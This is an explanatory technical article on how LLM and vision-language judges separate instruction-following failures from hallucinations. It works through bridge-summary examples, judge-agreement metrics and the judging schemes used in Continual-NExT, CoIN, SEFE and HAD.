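# Using a language model as judge to separate instruction-following failures from hallucination in generated text and images

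## What a judge must decide when an output is wrong

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its outputs contain errors, and there are usually far too many outputs for people to read, so developers often use a second model to check them. An LLM judge is a language model, or a vision-language model where the output includes images, prompted or trained to grade another model's output. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, describes judging as a function. The function takes the type of evaluation (grading one item, comparing two, or ranking a list), the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference. It returns a score, rank or category, and can add an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

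A judge that sorts errors into categories normally works on one output at a time. Its prompt contains the user's request, the output and a definition of each error category. Depending on the task, the prompt also contains a source document, an image or a reference answer (a stored correct answer to compare with the output). The judge then returns a category, often with a few sentences of reasoning.

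An instruction-following failure is an output that does not do what the user asked or breaks a stated requirement. A hallucination is content unsupported by the reference the evaluator has chosen.

Instruction-following failures and hallucinations affect users differently. Someone who asked for bullet points and got a paragraph sees the fault at once and can ask again. A wrong date in a summary looks like a right one, so the reader finds it only by checking the source, which the summary was supposed to spare them.

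Instruction-following failures and hallucinations also need different remedies. A few lines of code can count bullet points and reject a bad format. For invented facts, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure, which prevents inventions but adds no knowledge, from supplying it with retrieved documents, which adds knowledge.

Fixing one failure can also worsen the other. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B to answer from supplied passages, then trained it on general instructions. The second stage raised its instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74. But on tasks where it had to put a passage into its own words, its faithfulness score (how well the passage supports the answer) fell from 0.82 to 0.55. They also trained Vicuna-7B, a model that already followed instructions, on passage-based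 tasks, and its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain part of that drop, but the score still fell 22% among answers of similar length. These models are old and small, and the size of the trade-off may be quite different today. Even so, a team that mistakes one kind of error for the other could easily choose training that makes the actual problem worse.

### Hallucination relative to what?

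Instruction-following is easier to define than hallucination. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) restricts it to requirements that the prompt states explicitly. By this definition, a summary with four bullets is a failure if the user asked for three, but a summary that is duller than the user hoped is not.

Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

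One proposal is that every evaluation should specify a "reference world", which determines what is true, and a policy for handling conflicts between sources. The evaluator breaks the output into claims and marks each one true, false or unknown against that reference. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is marked false.

Evaluators use at least four references:

- **A supplied source.** Content that a document or image provided with the request does not support is ungrounded. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, use this definition and accept its odd consequence: if the passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless has hallucinated.
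- **World knowledge.** Here the hallucination is a factual error, and the odorless water is fine.
- **A reference answer.** Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual-NExT*, describe hallucinated responses as ones that mostly fit the form the instruction demands but differ significantly from the stored correct answer. This is convenient to check, but it can sweep in slips of reasoning or misreadings. Liu and colleagues object to exactly that, since they do not count every wrong answer as a hallucination.
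- **The prompt.** A request for a picture of a dog on a beach may come with no document and no correct answer. The only thing against which to check an unrequested second dog is the request itself, so both kinds of failure use the same yardstick.

Bang and colleagues also compare the output with the model's training data. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics were held and it answers Tokyo, they count the answer as a factual error but not a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned.

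Under each definition, a judge must also decide whether a claim is a hallucination when the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. Liu and colleagues mark a claim that nobody can settle as unknown and do not automatically count it as a hallucination. Many checks against a supplied document do count such a claim, because the document does not support it.

All this makes hallucination rates hard to compare. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) puts several human-labeled datasets into one format and measures the share of words that people marked as hallucinated. For summaries, the share was 3% in one dataset and 46.6% in another. Huang and Lane think that differences in annotation guidelines and in the models that wrote the summaries both contribute, but the rates alone don't show how much each does.

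### One request and four faulty summaries

Suppose a user supplies this short document:

> The Golden Gate Bridge links San Francisco to Marin County. Work began in January 1933, and the bridge opened in May 1937. Joseph Strauss was the chief engineer.

The user asks for a summary in exactly three bullet points, using only the document. Requests like this are common in benchmarks. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one that forbids outside knowledge and demands exactly three bullet points in each section. Here are four ways to get the bridge summary wrong.

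| Summary | Three bullets? | Document supports it? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph with every fact right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three bullets, one giving the opening year as 1941 | Yes | No | No |
| A paragraph giving the opening year as 1941 | No | No | No |
| Three bullets, the last adding that the main span was the world's longest until 1964 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two are simple because one breaks the format and the other gets a fact wrong. The paragraph with the 1941 date has both faults, and they are separate. An editor could correct the date without adding the bullets, or add the bullets without correcting the date.

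In the summary with the 1964 record, by contrast, the added clause is both ungrounded and a breach of an instruction. It is true, but it is not in the document, and the user said to use only the document. Deleting it fixes both problems. If a judge has to label the error as either an instruction-following failure or a hallucination, the text doesn't determine which label is right, so the evaluator has to supply a convention.

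Evaluators differ in how they classify output that adds information from outside the supplied text. Kamoi and colleagues classify it under faithfulness to the context, which requires that a response not draw on what the model already knows when the input forbids other sources. Bao and colleagues label content "benign" when it is clearly a hallucination relative to the passage but is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic.

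Counting questionable and benign hallucinations can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues chose the summaries in FaithBench because automatic detectors disagreed about them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49.2% of its summaries in that set and ranked fourth of ten models. When questionable and benign cases were also counted, the figure rose to 83.6% and the model tied for seventh.

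The words "using only the document" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the 1941 date breaks that instruction as well, because it did not come from the document. Every ungrounded claim in response to such a request would then also be an instruction-following failure. The more natural reading is that the model used the document but misreported it. The judge's prompt has to specify which reading applies, or the judge will decide case by case.

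### Four ways of handling the overlap

The simplest scheme gives each output one label and uses a precedence rule to choose when two labels fit. Qiao and colleagues label an output that contains both a hallucination and an instruction-following failure as "instruction unfollowing", their term for the latter. The category counts then add up to the total number of wrong outputs, but the hallucination count excludes hallucinations in outputs that also failed to follow instructions, so it understates how often hallucination occurs.

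A multi-label scheme lets the judge give an output every label that fits, which loses the least information. But the percentages no longer sum to 100, and a single clause like the 1964 record is counted under two labels.

A gate removes outputs that don't follow the request before the judge checks their facts. Without this step, a grounding score would reward outputs that say nothing. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a study of how models retrieve facts from long texts, gives the extreme case of a model that refuses every question and gets a perfect faithfulness score.

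The result depends on how strict the gate is and how the evaluator counts the responses the gate removes. Jacovi and colleagues check whether a response sufficiently addresses the request. The accurate paragraph about the bridge might well pass that test, but it would fail a gate that counts bullets. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later version of the same benchmark, marks the removed responses as inaccurate, so its final score combines the two failures.

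The last option makes one category a subtype of the other. *HAD* (2025) and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) both count a wrong format or length as hallucination. *HalluScan* (2026) lists "instruction hallucination" as a third kind, alongside factual errors and unfaithfulness to the context. For Liu and colleagues, however, a system that has correct beliefs about its situation but ignores the goal has an instruction-following problem and has not hallucinated. Their use of the word "hallucination" seems better, if only because the accurate paragraph about the bridge contains nothing made up.

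Applied to the four bridge summaries, with the natural reading of "using only the document", the schemes give these results:

| Summary | One label, instruction wins | Several labels | Gate that counts bullets | Instruction failure as a subtype of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate paragraph | Instruction | Instruction | Removed | Hallucination |
| Bullets with 1941 | Hallucination | Hallucination | Ungrounded | Hallucination |
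| Paragraph with 1941 | Instruction | Both | Removed | Hallucination |
| Bullets with the 1964 record | Instruction | Both | Ungrounded | Hallucination |
| **Hallucinations counted** | **1** | **3** | **2** | **4** |

Judges can count one, two, three or four hallucinations in the same four summaries without any of them making a mistake. Even the gate's count of two is ambiguous as a rate, because it is half of the summaries the model wrote but all of the summaries checked for grounding.

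### Measuring whether the judge agrees with people

A judge can also be wrong. The usual test is to have people label a sample of outputs and compare the judge's labels with theirs. For example, if people read 100 summaries and find hallucinations in 10, the judge labels the same 100 to see whether it flags the same 10.

| | Judge: hallucination | Judge: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: hallucination** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
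| **People: none** | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| **Total** | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 4 + 86 = 90 summaries, so raw agreement is 90%. However, agreement is lower in the top row.

Recall is the share of real errors that the judge catches, here 4 of 10, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, here 4 of 90, or about 4%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 4 of 8, or 50%.

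F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. It is 0.44 for the hallucination class and 0.95 for the "none" class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.69, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. It is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the people and the judge each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Here, the people label 10% of cases "hallucination" and the judge labels 8%. By chance, both would choose "hallucination" in 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of cases and "none" in 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%, so pₑ is 0.836. With an observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39.

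A judge that never flags anything would still have 90% raw agreement, because it would agree with the people on all 90 sound summaries. Its recall and kappa would both be zero, and its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

Real judges come close to this. Jacovi and colleagues tested GPT-4o with several prompts on responses that were mostly well grounded. With one prompt the judge matched the human labels 83.7% of the time while passing 98.4% of the ungrounded responses, and its macro-F1 was 47%. With another prompt the same model passed only 32.3% of them, and macro-F1 rose to 69.7%. Raw accuracy *fell*, to 80.5%, so anyone who chose between these two prompts by accuracy would have kept the useless one. (Jacovi and colleagues treat "accurate" as the positive class, so what they list as the false positive rate is the share of bad responses that got through. It is worth checking which way round a paper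 has its classes.)

Kappa falls further below raw agreement when one label is much more common than the others. On RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the right one is equally likely to come first or second. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels there 94.3% of the time and had a kappa of 0.88, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). In one study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), where a single rating dominated, agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.59.

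Norman and colleagues' most striking result is that 85% agreement on the MT-Bench benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, but chance agreement explains only part of that difference. They put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa near 0.78. Most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.48 probably comes from ties, because their agreement figure excludes every item that people called a tie.

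Some researchers distrust kappa on lopsided data for the opposite reason, that it can fall sharply even when a judge is doing well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out on these grounds and reports two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. Neither would help with the table above. PABAK is 0.80 for both the judge that catches four hallucinations in ten and the judge that catches none. AC1 is slightly higher for the judge that catches none (0.89 versus 0.88). For a rare error, recall and the false positive rate are more informative than any single summary statistic.

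*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) criticizes macro-F1 by comparing two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were real safety violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on both accuracy and macro-F1. The paper prefers A, which has the higher average of recall on violations and recall on sound responses. It argues that A is better at telling the two classes apart and so is better at showing which of two models misbehaves more. That is a fair argument for comparing models, but A's raw count gives a much worse estimate of how common violations are. A flagged 196 responses and B flagged 116, compared with 83 real violations.

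All of these measures treat the human labels as correct, but people also disagree with each other. In another study that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Most of Bao and colleagues' annotators were specialists in hallucination, yet before discussion their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. If annotators must give the 1964 clause a single label, some will choose one label and some the other, and a judge will lose points whichever it picks.

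## Continual-NExT: one label per error, with instruction failure taking precedence

Continual learning means training one model on a series of tasks without starting from scratch each time. Forgetting is the drop in performance on earlier tasks that later training tends to cause.

Qiao and colleagues built Continual-NExT to study forgetting in models that both read and produce text and images. They trained one such model, SEED-X, on six tasks in turn, each from a public dataset: answering questions about photographs (VQAv2), naming the object in a picture (ImageNet), drawing a picture from a caption (Flickr30k), answering questions about book covers (OCR-VQA), giving the coordinates of a box around a described object (RefCOCO) and editing a picture (HQEdit). After each stage, they tested the model on every task it had learned so far.

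Continual-NExT compares several training methods, three of which are relevant here. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. MoELoRA splits those matrices into four "experts" and learns how to weight them. MAGE, the paper's own method, keeps separate matrices for reading text, reading images, producing text and producing images, and updates only the ones the current task uses.

With plain LoRA, accuracy on the photograph questions fell from 59.68% just after the model learned them to 18.40% at the end. An error could mean that the model still recognized what was in the photograph but answered in a form that no longer matched the stored answer, or that it answered in the right form but was wrong. To tell these apart, Qiao and colleagues had an LLM judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, sort the errors into instruction unfollowing, hallucination and "others".

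### Three prompts and one rule

The judge works from a different prompt for each kind of task.

| Task | What the judge receives | Instruction unfollowing | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Question, answer, reference answer | The answer fails to follow the "semantic intent or constraints" of the instruction | The answer adds false or unsupported information "not grounded in the given label", usually in the form requested |
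| Image generation | Instruction, generated image | The image fails to follow the intent or constraints of the instruction | The image adds false or unsupported information not grounded in the instruction, usually in the form requested |
| Image editing | Source image, instruction, edited image | The edit omits a required change, makes a wrong one or contradicts the instruction | The edit adds elements, attributes or changes that the instruction neither requests nor implies |

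"Others" covers any remaining error. In the editing prompt, it includes minor artifacts and ambiguous cases.

All three prompts end with the precedence rule that instruction unfollowing wins over hallucination.

The judge checks text for hallucination against the reference answer, generated images against the prompt, and edited images against the prompt and the source image. The paper then averages the results for all three into one hallucination score.

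### Applying the prompts to test items

One of the book-cover questions in the test set asks who wrote the book. It requires a single word or phrase, and it also tells the model to reply "Unanswerable" if it has too little information. The reference answer is Amy Knapp. Here is how the text prompt would handle four invented replies:

- "Sandra Boynton" has the right form and the wrong name, so it is a hallucination.
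- "The author of this book is Amy Knapp" has the right name but is a full sentence. If the accuracy check rejects it, it is instruction unfollowing.
- "The author of this book is Sandra Boynton" has both faults, so the precedence rule makes it instruction unfollowing.
- "Unanswerable" has an allowed form and invents nothing. Whether it follows the instruction depends on whether the author's name is legible on the cover, and the judge doesn't have the cover.

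The last case arises because the text judge receives the question, the answer and the reference answer but no image, even though every text task in the benchmark is about an image.

The missing image also affects how ordinary wrong answers are labeled. One ImageNet test picture has the reference answer "Recreational vehicle". If the model replies "Bus", the reply has the right form but differs from the reference answer, so it counts as a hallucination under the prompt. It gets that label whether the model misread the picture, confused two classes or named a bus that is actually in the background. Qiao and colleagues could easily have supplied the image, since Qwen3-VL accepts images and their other two prompts include them.

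The prompt for generated images has a different problem, because its two main categories overlap almost completely. One test caption describes a woman in a black long-sleeve top and blue jeans kneading bread. If the model draws her in a red top, the image breaks a stated constraint, so the error counts as instruction unfollowing. The red top is also information "not grounded in the given instruction", so it counts as hallucination too. Almost any wrong detail fits both definitions, and the precedence rule then assigns it to instruction unfollowing.

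What remains for hallucination is an image that gets every stated detail right and adds something, such as a second woman. Yet any picture of this scene has to add things the caption leaves out, like a table or the color of the wall. The prompt gives the judge no test for which additions count. (Other evaluators of generated images draw this boundary in quite different places.)

The editing prompt is better. It classifies missing, wrong and contradictory changes as instruction unfollowing, and unrequested changes as hallucination. The judge can make this distinction because the source image shows what should have stayed the same.

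The reply format also conflicts with the precedence rule. The rule requires one label, but the reply template has a field called "error_types" that lists all three. (In the editing prompt the list has no brackets, so the template isn't valid JSON.) A judge that imitates the template may therefore return two or three labels, and Qiao and colleagues don't explain how they handled such replies.

None of the prompts includes "no error" as a possible answer. This does little harm for text, because comparing the generated answers with the stored ones already shows which are wrong. Generated images have no such check, and the paper doesn't explain which of them count as errors.

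### Scores that add up exactly

Qiao and colleagues report the category scores for three methods. The last two columns below show the sum of each method's category scores and its forgetting score, which they report separately.

| Method | Instruction unfollowing | Hallucination | Others | Sum | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.07 | 11.11 | 0.18 | 20.36 | 20.36 |
| MoELoRA | 8.47 | 10.53 | 0.08 | 19.08 | 19.08 |
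| MAGE | 4.42 | 7.48 | 0.36 | 12.26 | 12.26 |

The forgetting score is the average loss over the first five tasks. For each task, it takes the accuracy just after the model learned the task and subtracts the accuracy at the end. (The formula in the paper subtracts from the best earlier accuracy instead. That would give LoRA 23.09, so it isn't the formula behind the reported numbers.)

In every row, the category values add up to the forgetting score to two decimal places, so the categories account for the whole loss without overlap.

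A partition needs exclusive labels, because an answer counted under two categories would push the sum above the total. The precedence rule supplies them.

Exclusive labels don't fully explain the match, though. According to the paper's formulas, the hallucination score counts outputs that are hallucinations at the end of training but weren't just after the model learned the task. The formulas for the other two categories have the same form. All three scores therefore count new errors, whereas forgetting is a net loss, and the number of new errors usually differs from the net loss.

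Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly just after learning the task. By the end, it gets 25 of those 60 wrong but correctly answers 5 that it used to get wrong, for a total of 40 correct. Forgetting is 60 − 40 = 20. If another 4 questions were wrong both times but moved from one error category to another, the formulas count 25 + 4 = 29 new errors.

In general, the sum of the category scores exceeds forgetting by the number of questions gained plus the number that switched category. They are equal only if the model gained no answers and no persistent error switched category, which seems unlikely. Under LoRA, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 65.19% to 78.80% one stage after the model learned it, then fell to 61.01% by the end. The model must have gained many answers along the way, and an exact match would require it to have lost all of them again.

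More likely, Qiao and colleagues computed something other than what the formulas state. If they subtracted the earlier number of errors in each category from the later number, the differences would add up to the net loss. In the example, errors rise from 40 to 60, so the three changes must sum to 20. The researchers could also have scaled the proportions of the judge's labels to fit the forgetting score. Depending on the calculation, "11.11" could be the share of answers that turned into hallucinations, the net growth in hallucinations, or a portion of the total loss.

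### How little the images contribute

Subtraction would work for text, where each answer is right or wrong, but not for images, whose "accuracy" is a CLIP score. CLIP is a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. A score of 31.18 on Flickr30k is a degree of similarity, not the percentage of pictures that were correct. There is no natural way to convert a small fall in similarity into a number of hallucinations.

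This hardly affects the totals because images contribute almost nothing to them. Each task's contribution to the forgetting score is its drop in accuracy, calculated from the paper's figures, divided by five.

| Task | LoRA: after learning → end | Points of forgetting | MAGE: after learning → end | Points of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (photograph questions) | 59.68 → 18.40 | 8.26 | 62.10 → 45.42 | 3.34 |
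| ImageNet (object names) | 65.19 → 61.01 | 0.84 | 68.35 → 68.02 | 0.07 |
| Flickr30k (image generation) | 31.18 → 30.60 | 0.12 | 31.26 → 31.44 | −0.04 |
| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 41.22 → 19.38 | 4.37 | 37.09 → 27.28 | 1.96 |
| RefCOCO (boxes) | 66.60 → 32.70 | 6.78 | 68.74 → 34.10 | 6.93 |
| HQEdit (image editing) | learned last | – | learned last | – |

Image generation supplies about 0.12 of LoRA's 20.36 points. Under MAGE, image generation improves slightly, so its loss is negative, which a count of new errors could never be. Image editing contributes nothing because the model learns it last, with no later training to make it forget. The editing prompt, which has the clearest definitions of the three prompts, therefore has no effect on the published scores.

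Qiao and colleagues also ran MAGE with the tasks in reverse order, which puts image editing first. Total forgetting barely changed, at 12.17. They give a breakdown by category only for the original order, though one for the reversed run would have used the editing prompt.

A steady CLIP score is also weak evidence that SEED-X still draws as well as before. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, taught four models of this kind to draw 19 specific subjects, one after another, from a few reference photographs each, and tracked how well the models could still draw the first subject. For one model, Chameleon, the CLIP similarity between text and image fell only from 0.21 to 0.18, while its score on Q-Align, which they use to check whether the picture still matches the subject semantically, fell from 0.46 to 0.06. Ordinary image generation held up much better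 in their experiments, and Flickr30k captions are ordinary requests, so SEED-X may well have kept its ability.

RefCOCO, where the model answers with box coordinates, accounts for more than half of MAGE's points in the table (6.93 of 12.26), so MAGE's split between hallucination and instruction unfollowing depends heavily on how the judge labels misplaced boxes. Suppose the model returns four coordinates in the correct format but puts the box around the wrong person. Under the prompt's wording, this looks like a hallucination, because the form is right and the content differs from the reference answer. But the instruction was to give the box for a particular person, so a judge could reasonably decide that the model failed to follow it. The judge has only the two sets of coordinates to help it decide.

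About 90% of MAGE's improvement over LoRA, by contrast, comes from the questions about photographs and book covers. MAGE does slightly worse than LoRA on the boxes.

### No human labels and no count of double errors

Qiao and colleagues report no comparison between this judge and human labels. This doesn't affect total forgetting, which is calculated from accuracy and CLIP scores, but the split between categories depends entirely on the judge. Under LoRA, hallucination exceeds instruction unfollowing by 2.04 points. The two categories would be equal if about one in eleven of the errors the judge labeled hallucinations were really instruction failures, with no mistakes in the other direction. The judge could easily be off by that much, because it doesn't see the image and its category definitions overlap. The scores therefore can't establish that hallucination is the larger cause of forgetting.

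Small differences between methods are even harder to interpret. Over three runs with different random seeds, LoRA's total forgetting score had a standard deviation of 0.31. Qiao and colleagues report no standard deviation for the category scores. They note that "others" is higher under MAGE than under LoRA (0.36 against 0.18) and suggest that some errors moved there from the two main categories, but a difference of 0.18 could just as well be noise.

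Continual-NExT also doesn't report how many outputs showed both errors, so its hallucination score is only a minimum. Taking the scores at face value, the maximum is the sum of the hallucination and instruction-failure scores, which would apply if every instruction failure also contained a hallucination. Hallucination-related forgetting could then be anywhere from 11.11 to 20.18 (11.11 + 9.07) for LoRA, and from 7.48 to 11.90 for MAGE.

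These ranges overlap. If few of LoRA's instruction failures contained false content and nearly all of MAGE's did, MAGE would not have reduced hallucination. Such a large difference between the two methods would be surprising, but nothing in the paper rules it out. The fall in instruction unfollowing from 9.07 to 4.42 is more certain, because that category already includes outputs with both errors, but it still depends on the judge recognizing instruction failures.

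Counting the overlap would have taken almost no extra work. The judge could return every label that fits, as the reply template already allows, and a line of code could then apply the precedence rule. The published scores would still sum to the total, and readers would also know how many outputs had both errors. Kamoi and colleagues let annotators give one response several labels, so they could measure overlap directly.

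The choice of methods also limits the conclusions. LoRA and MoELoRA have the two highest forgetting scores of the eight methods compared. MAGE's closest competitor, PGP, scores 13.54, but the paper gives no breakdown for it. MAGE may be unusually good at preventing instruction failures, or any method that forgets as little as MAGE does may have a similar split.

### Earlier attempts to separate form from knowledge

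Before Continual-NExT, *CoIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already distinguished forgetting the required form of an answer from forgetting its content. They trained three models on eight tasks in sequence and scored every output twice. "Truth alignment" compared the output with the reference answer and required the right form. For "reasoning capability", a text-only judge (Qwen1.5-32B) graded the key information from 0 to 10, regardless of form. They treated truth alignment as the sum of reasoning capability and instruction following, so the gap between the two scores indicates how much the model lost by failing to follow instructions.

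On average, LLaVA's strict score fell by 32.62 points and its score from the judge by only 10.88. Chen, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models had mainly forgotten how to follow instructions.

One of the paper's examples supports this well. A multiple-choice question asked for the letter of the correct option, which was B, and LLaVA answered "New Hampshire", the text of option B. The answer failed the strict comparison but got 10 out of 10 from the judge. In another example, LLaVA answered "Car" where the reference answer was "Pickup", which also failed the strict comparison but got 8 from the judge. The form of this answer was fine, but it was not specific enough. Subtracting one score from the other would still attribute the difference to instruction following, although LLaVA broke no instruction, so partial credit of this kind overstates the role of instruction failure.

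The scores for MiniGPT-v2's bounding boxes are hard to explain here too. At the end of training, the boxes scored 0.00 by strict comparison and 94 from the judge. Perhaps they were right but in a different coordinate format, or perhaps the judge scored them far too high without an image to check them against, but the two scores alone don't show which.

Unlike Qiao and colleagues, Chen, Zhu and colleagues checked their judge against people. They had AI researchers grade a sample of outputs using the same prompts, and found an average loss of 8.13 points, compared with 10.88 for the judge and 11.50 for GPT-4. The judge and the researchers differed much more on some individual tasks, though the paper treats the averages as close agreement. On ImageNet, the judge's score fell from 97 to 55, while the researchers' score fell only from 98 to 85. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about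 their own photographs, the judge's score rose by 5 points and the researchers' fell by 4. The main conclusion still holds, since the researchers found even less loss of knowledge than the judge did. But similar averages are weak evidence that the judge grades any given task correctly.

*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) named the two kinds of loss superficial forgetting and essential forgetting. In superficial forgetting, the answer's style drifts from what the task requires, and the model may or may not still have the knowledge. In essential forgetting, the answer has the correct format but the wrong content. Qiao and colleagues describe hallucination in nearly the same terms as essential forgetting, and include the SEFE training method among their baselines.

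SEFE also provides the best argument for the precedence rule. Suppose a model has just learned to draw boxes and now answers a multiple-choice question with four coordinates. Those coordinates don't show whether the model can still identify the right option. Calling the reply a hallucination would imply a loss of knowledge without evidence, so it makes sense to record only the instruction failure. The argument is weaker for a reply like "The author of this book is Sandra Boynton", which has the wrong form but still clearly gives a false name.

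Chen, Cong and colleagues separated the two kinds of forgetting by changing the training. They rewrote 20% of the examples for each task into four other answer styles, so that the model wouldn't learn only one. With LoRA, this raised the average strict score at the end of training from 41.59 to 47.88. The judge was supposed to ignore form, but its score also rose, from 61.75 to 69.59. Some of that gain may be knowledge that the new training preserved. The rest suggests that the judge had been marking the model down when it still had the knowledge but expressed it in an unusable form.

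They also found that the judge often gave a high score to the bare answer "Yes", even when it was irrelevant to the question. For these reasons, they relied mainly on the strict comparison and used the judge's scores as a supplement.

*SMoLoRA* (2024) builds the same distinction into the model, with one module for visual understanding and another for following instructions. In its case studies, each module alone fixed only its own kind of forgetting, and the model needed both modules to fix both kinds.

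Continual-NExT contains a natural experiment of this sort. Under LoRA, accuracy on the photograph questions had dropped to 18.94% after the model learned to generate images. One stage later, after training on book covers, it rose to 50.26%. Book covers can't have taught the model much about what is in ordinary photographs, but they did give it practice with the same instruction, to answer in a single word or phrase. Lost knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain much of the earlier drop. If the judge's categories are sound, it should label most of the errors that disappeared at that stage "instruction unfollowing". Qiao and colleagues could have checked this with the outputs they had, but they report category scores only for the end of training.

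Qiao and colleagues posted their paper on February 20, 2026, and do not seem to have revised it since. Later work on the same problem has used other measures. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) chose benchmarks that need no judge. They trained the model Janus-Pro-7B on Welsh text, then anime-style images, then medical text, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

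After the image stage, perplexity on general English text rose from 12.2 to 229.8, then fell to 12.1 after the medical stage. Perplexity on Welsh rose from 9.6 to 4,634 and then fell only to 40.8, almost exactly where it had been before the model saw any Welsh training text. By training for one more stage and measuring again, Colasurdo and colleagues could distinguish the temporary disruption of the model's English from the loss of its Welsh.

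## HAD: treating a broken instruction as a kind of hallucination

Qiao and colleagues kept instruction failure separate from hallucination, but a widely cited survey by Huang and colleagues, first posted in 2023, classifies it as a kind of hallucination. The survey divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world knowledge or can't be verified against it, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied or from the rest of the output. The three kinds of faithfulness hallucination are "instruction inconsistency," inconsistency with the supplied context, and logical inconsistency within the output.

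Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead answers, in English, that the capital is Paris. The answer is true, so it fits badly with their survey's abstract, which describes hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content". They count it as hallucination because people now use language models mainly by giving them instructions, so a model should be faithful to the instructions as well as to any documents. They include only unintentional departures from harmless requests, which excludes refusals on safety grounds.

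They also suggest that the two kinds of failure share a cause. As a model writes a long response, its attention tends to favor nearby text over the user's input, so it can stop following an instruction or depart from the source. It is unclear how much of either failure this explains.

### Eleven categories

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) trains a judge to apply a taxonomy of this kind. The largest version, HAD-14B, is a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. It reads a task and an output, then returns a type of hallucination (or none), the words at fault and a corrected output. The taxonomy has 11 types, given here under simplified names.

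| Compared with | Category | What is wrong with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Wrong task type | It performs a different kind of task |
| Instruction | Unmet requirement | It misses a requirement such as format, length, subject or tone |
| Input | Contradiction with input | It conflicts with the supplied content |
| Input | Baseless information | It adds unsupported content to a task that must stick to the input |
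| Input | Omission | It leaves out details that the task needs |
| Itself | Self-contradiction | It contradicts itself or reasons badly |
| Itself | Structural incoherence | It is repetitive, incomplete or disjointed |
| World knowledge | Factual recall error | It gets a single fact wrong |
| World knowledge | Factual inference error | It muddles several facts, such as the order of events |
| World knowledge | Fabricated entity | It invents a person, thing or concept |
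| World knowledge | Fictional attribution | It makes up a claim or quotation about something real |

In the paper's example of a wrong task type, the user asks for the sum of a list of numbers and the model removes the duplicates instead. The reply about Paris would also belong in this category.

Several definitions include exclusions to separate similar categories. "Wrong task type" excludes outputs that attempt the right task but break a detailed requirement. "Unmet requirement" covers failures to follow the instruction, but not contradictions of content. "Baseless information" doesn't apply when the task calls for new information, and "fictional attribution" excludes invented entities.

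These rules handle two of the four bridge summaries well. The accurate paragraph has an unmet requirement, and the bullets with the 1941 date contradict the input. The paragraph with the 1941 date has both errors, but HAD can return only one. The bullets with the 1964 record still fit two categories, baseless information and unmet requirement. The exclusion for contradictions doesn't rule out either one, because the added clause doesn't contradict anything.

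HAD uses "hallucination" broadly, even apart from instructions. One of its examples of structural incoherence is a pancake recipe that lists a quarter cup of milk twice. An output can fall into any of four HAD categories (wrong task type, unmet requirement, omission and structural incoherence) without containing anything made up. These categories account for 434 of the 1,124 hallucinations in HAD's test set, or 39%.

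### Errors made to order

Xu and colleagues started with correct outputs from public datasets for tasks such as summarization, question answering, paraphrasing and story writing. They gave GPT-4o a correct output, the definition of one category and three examples, and told it to insert exactly one error of that kind and change nothing else. GPT-4o then checked the results against a list of criteria, and 82.3% passed.

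The training set has 90,172 samples, about a third of them free of errors. It contains roughly 9,000 errors in each factual category but only about 2,500 in each of the two instruction categories.

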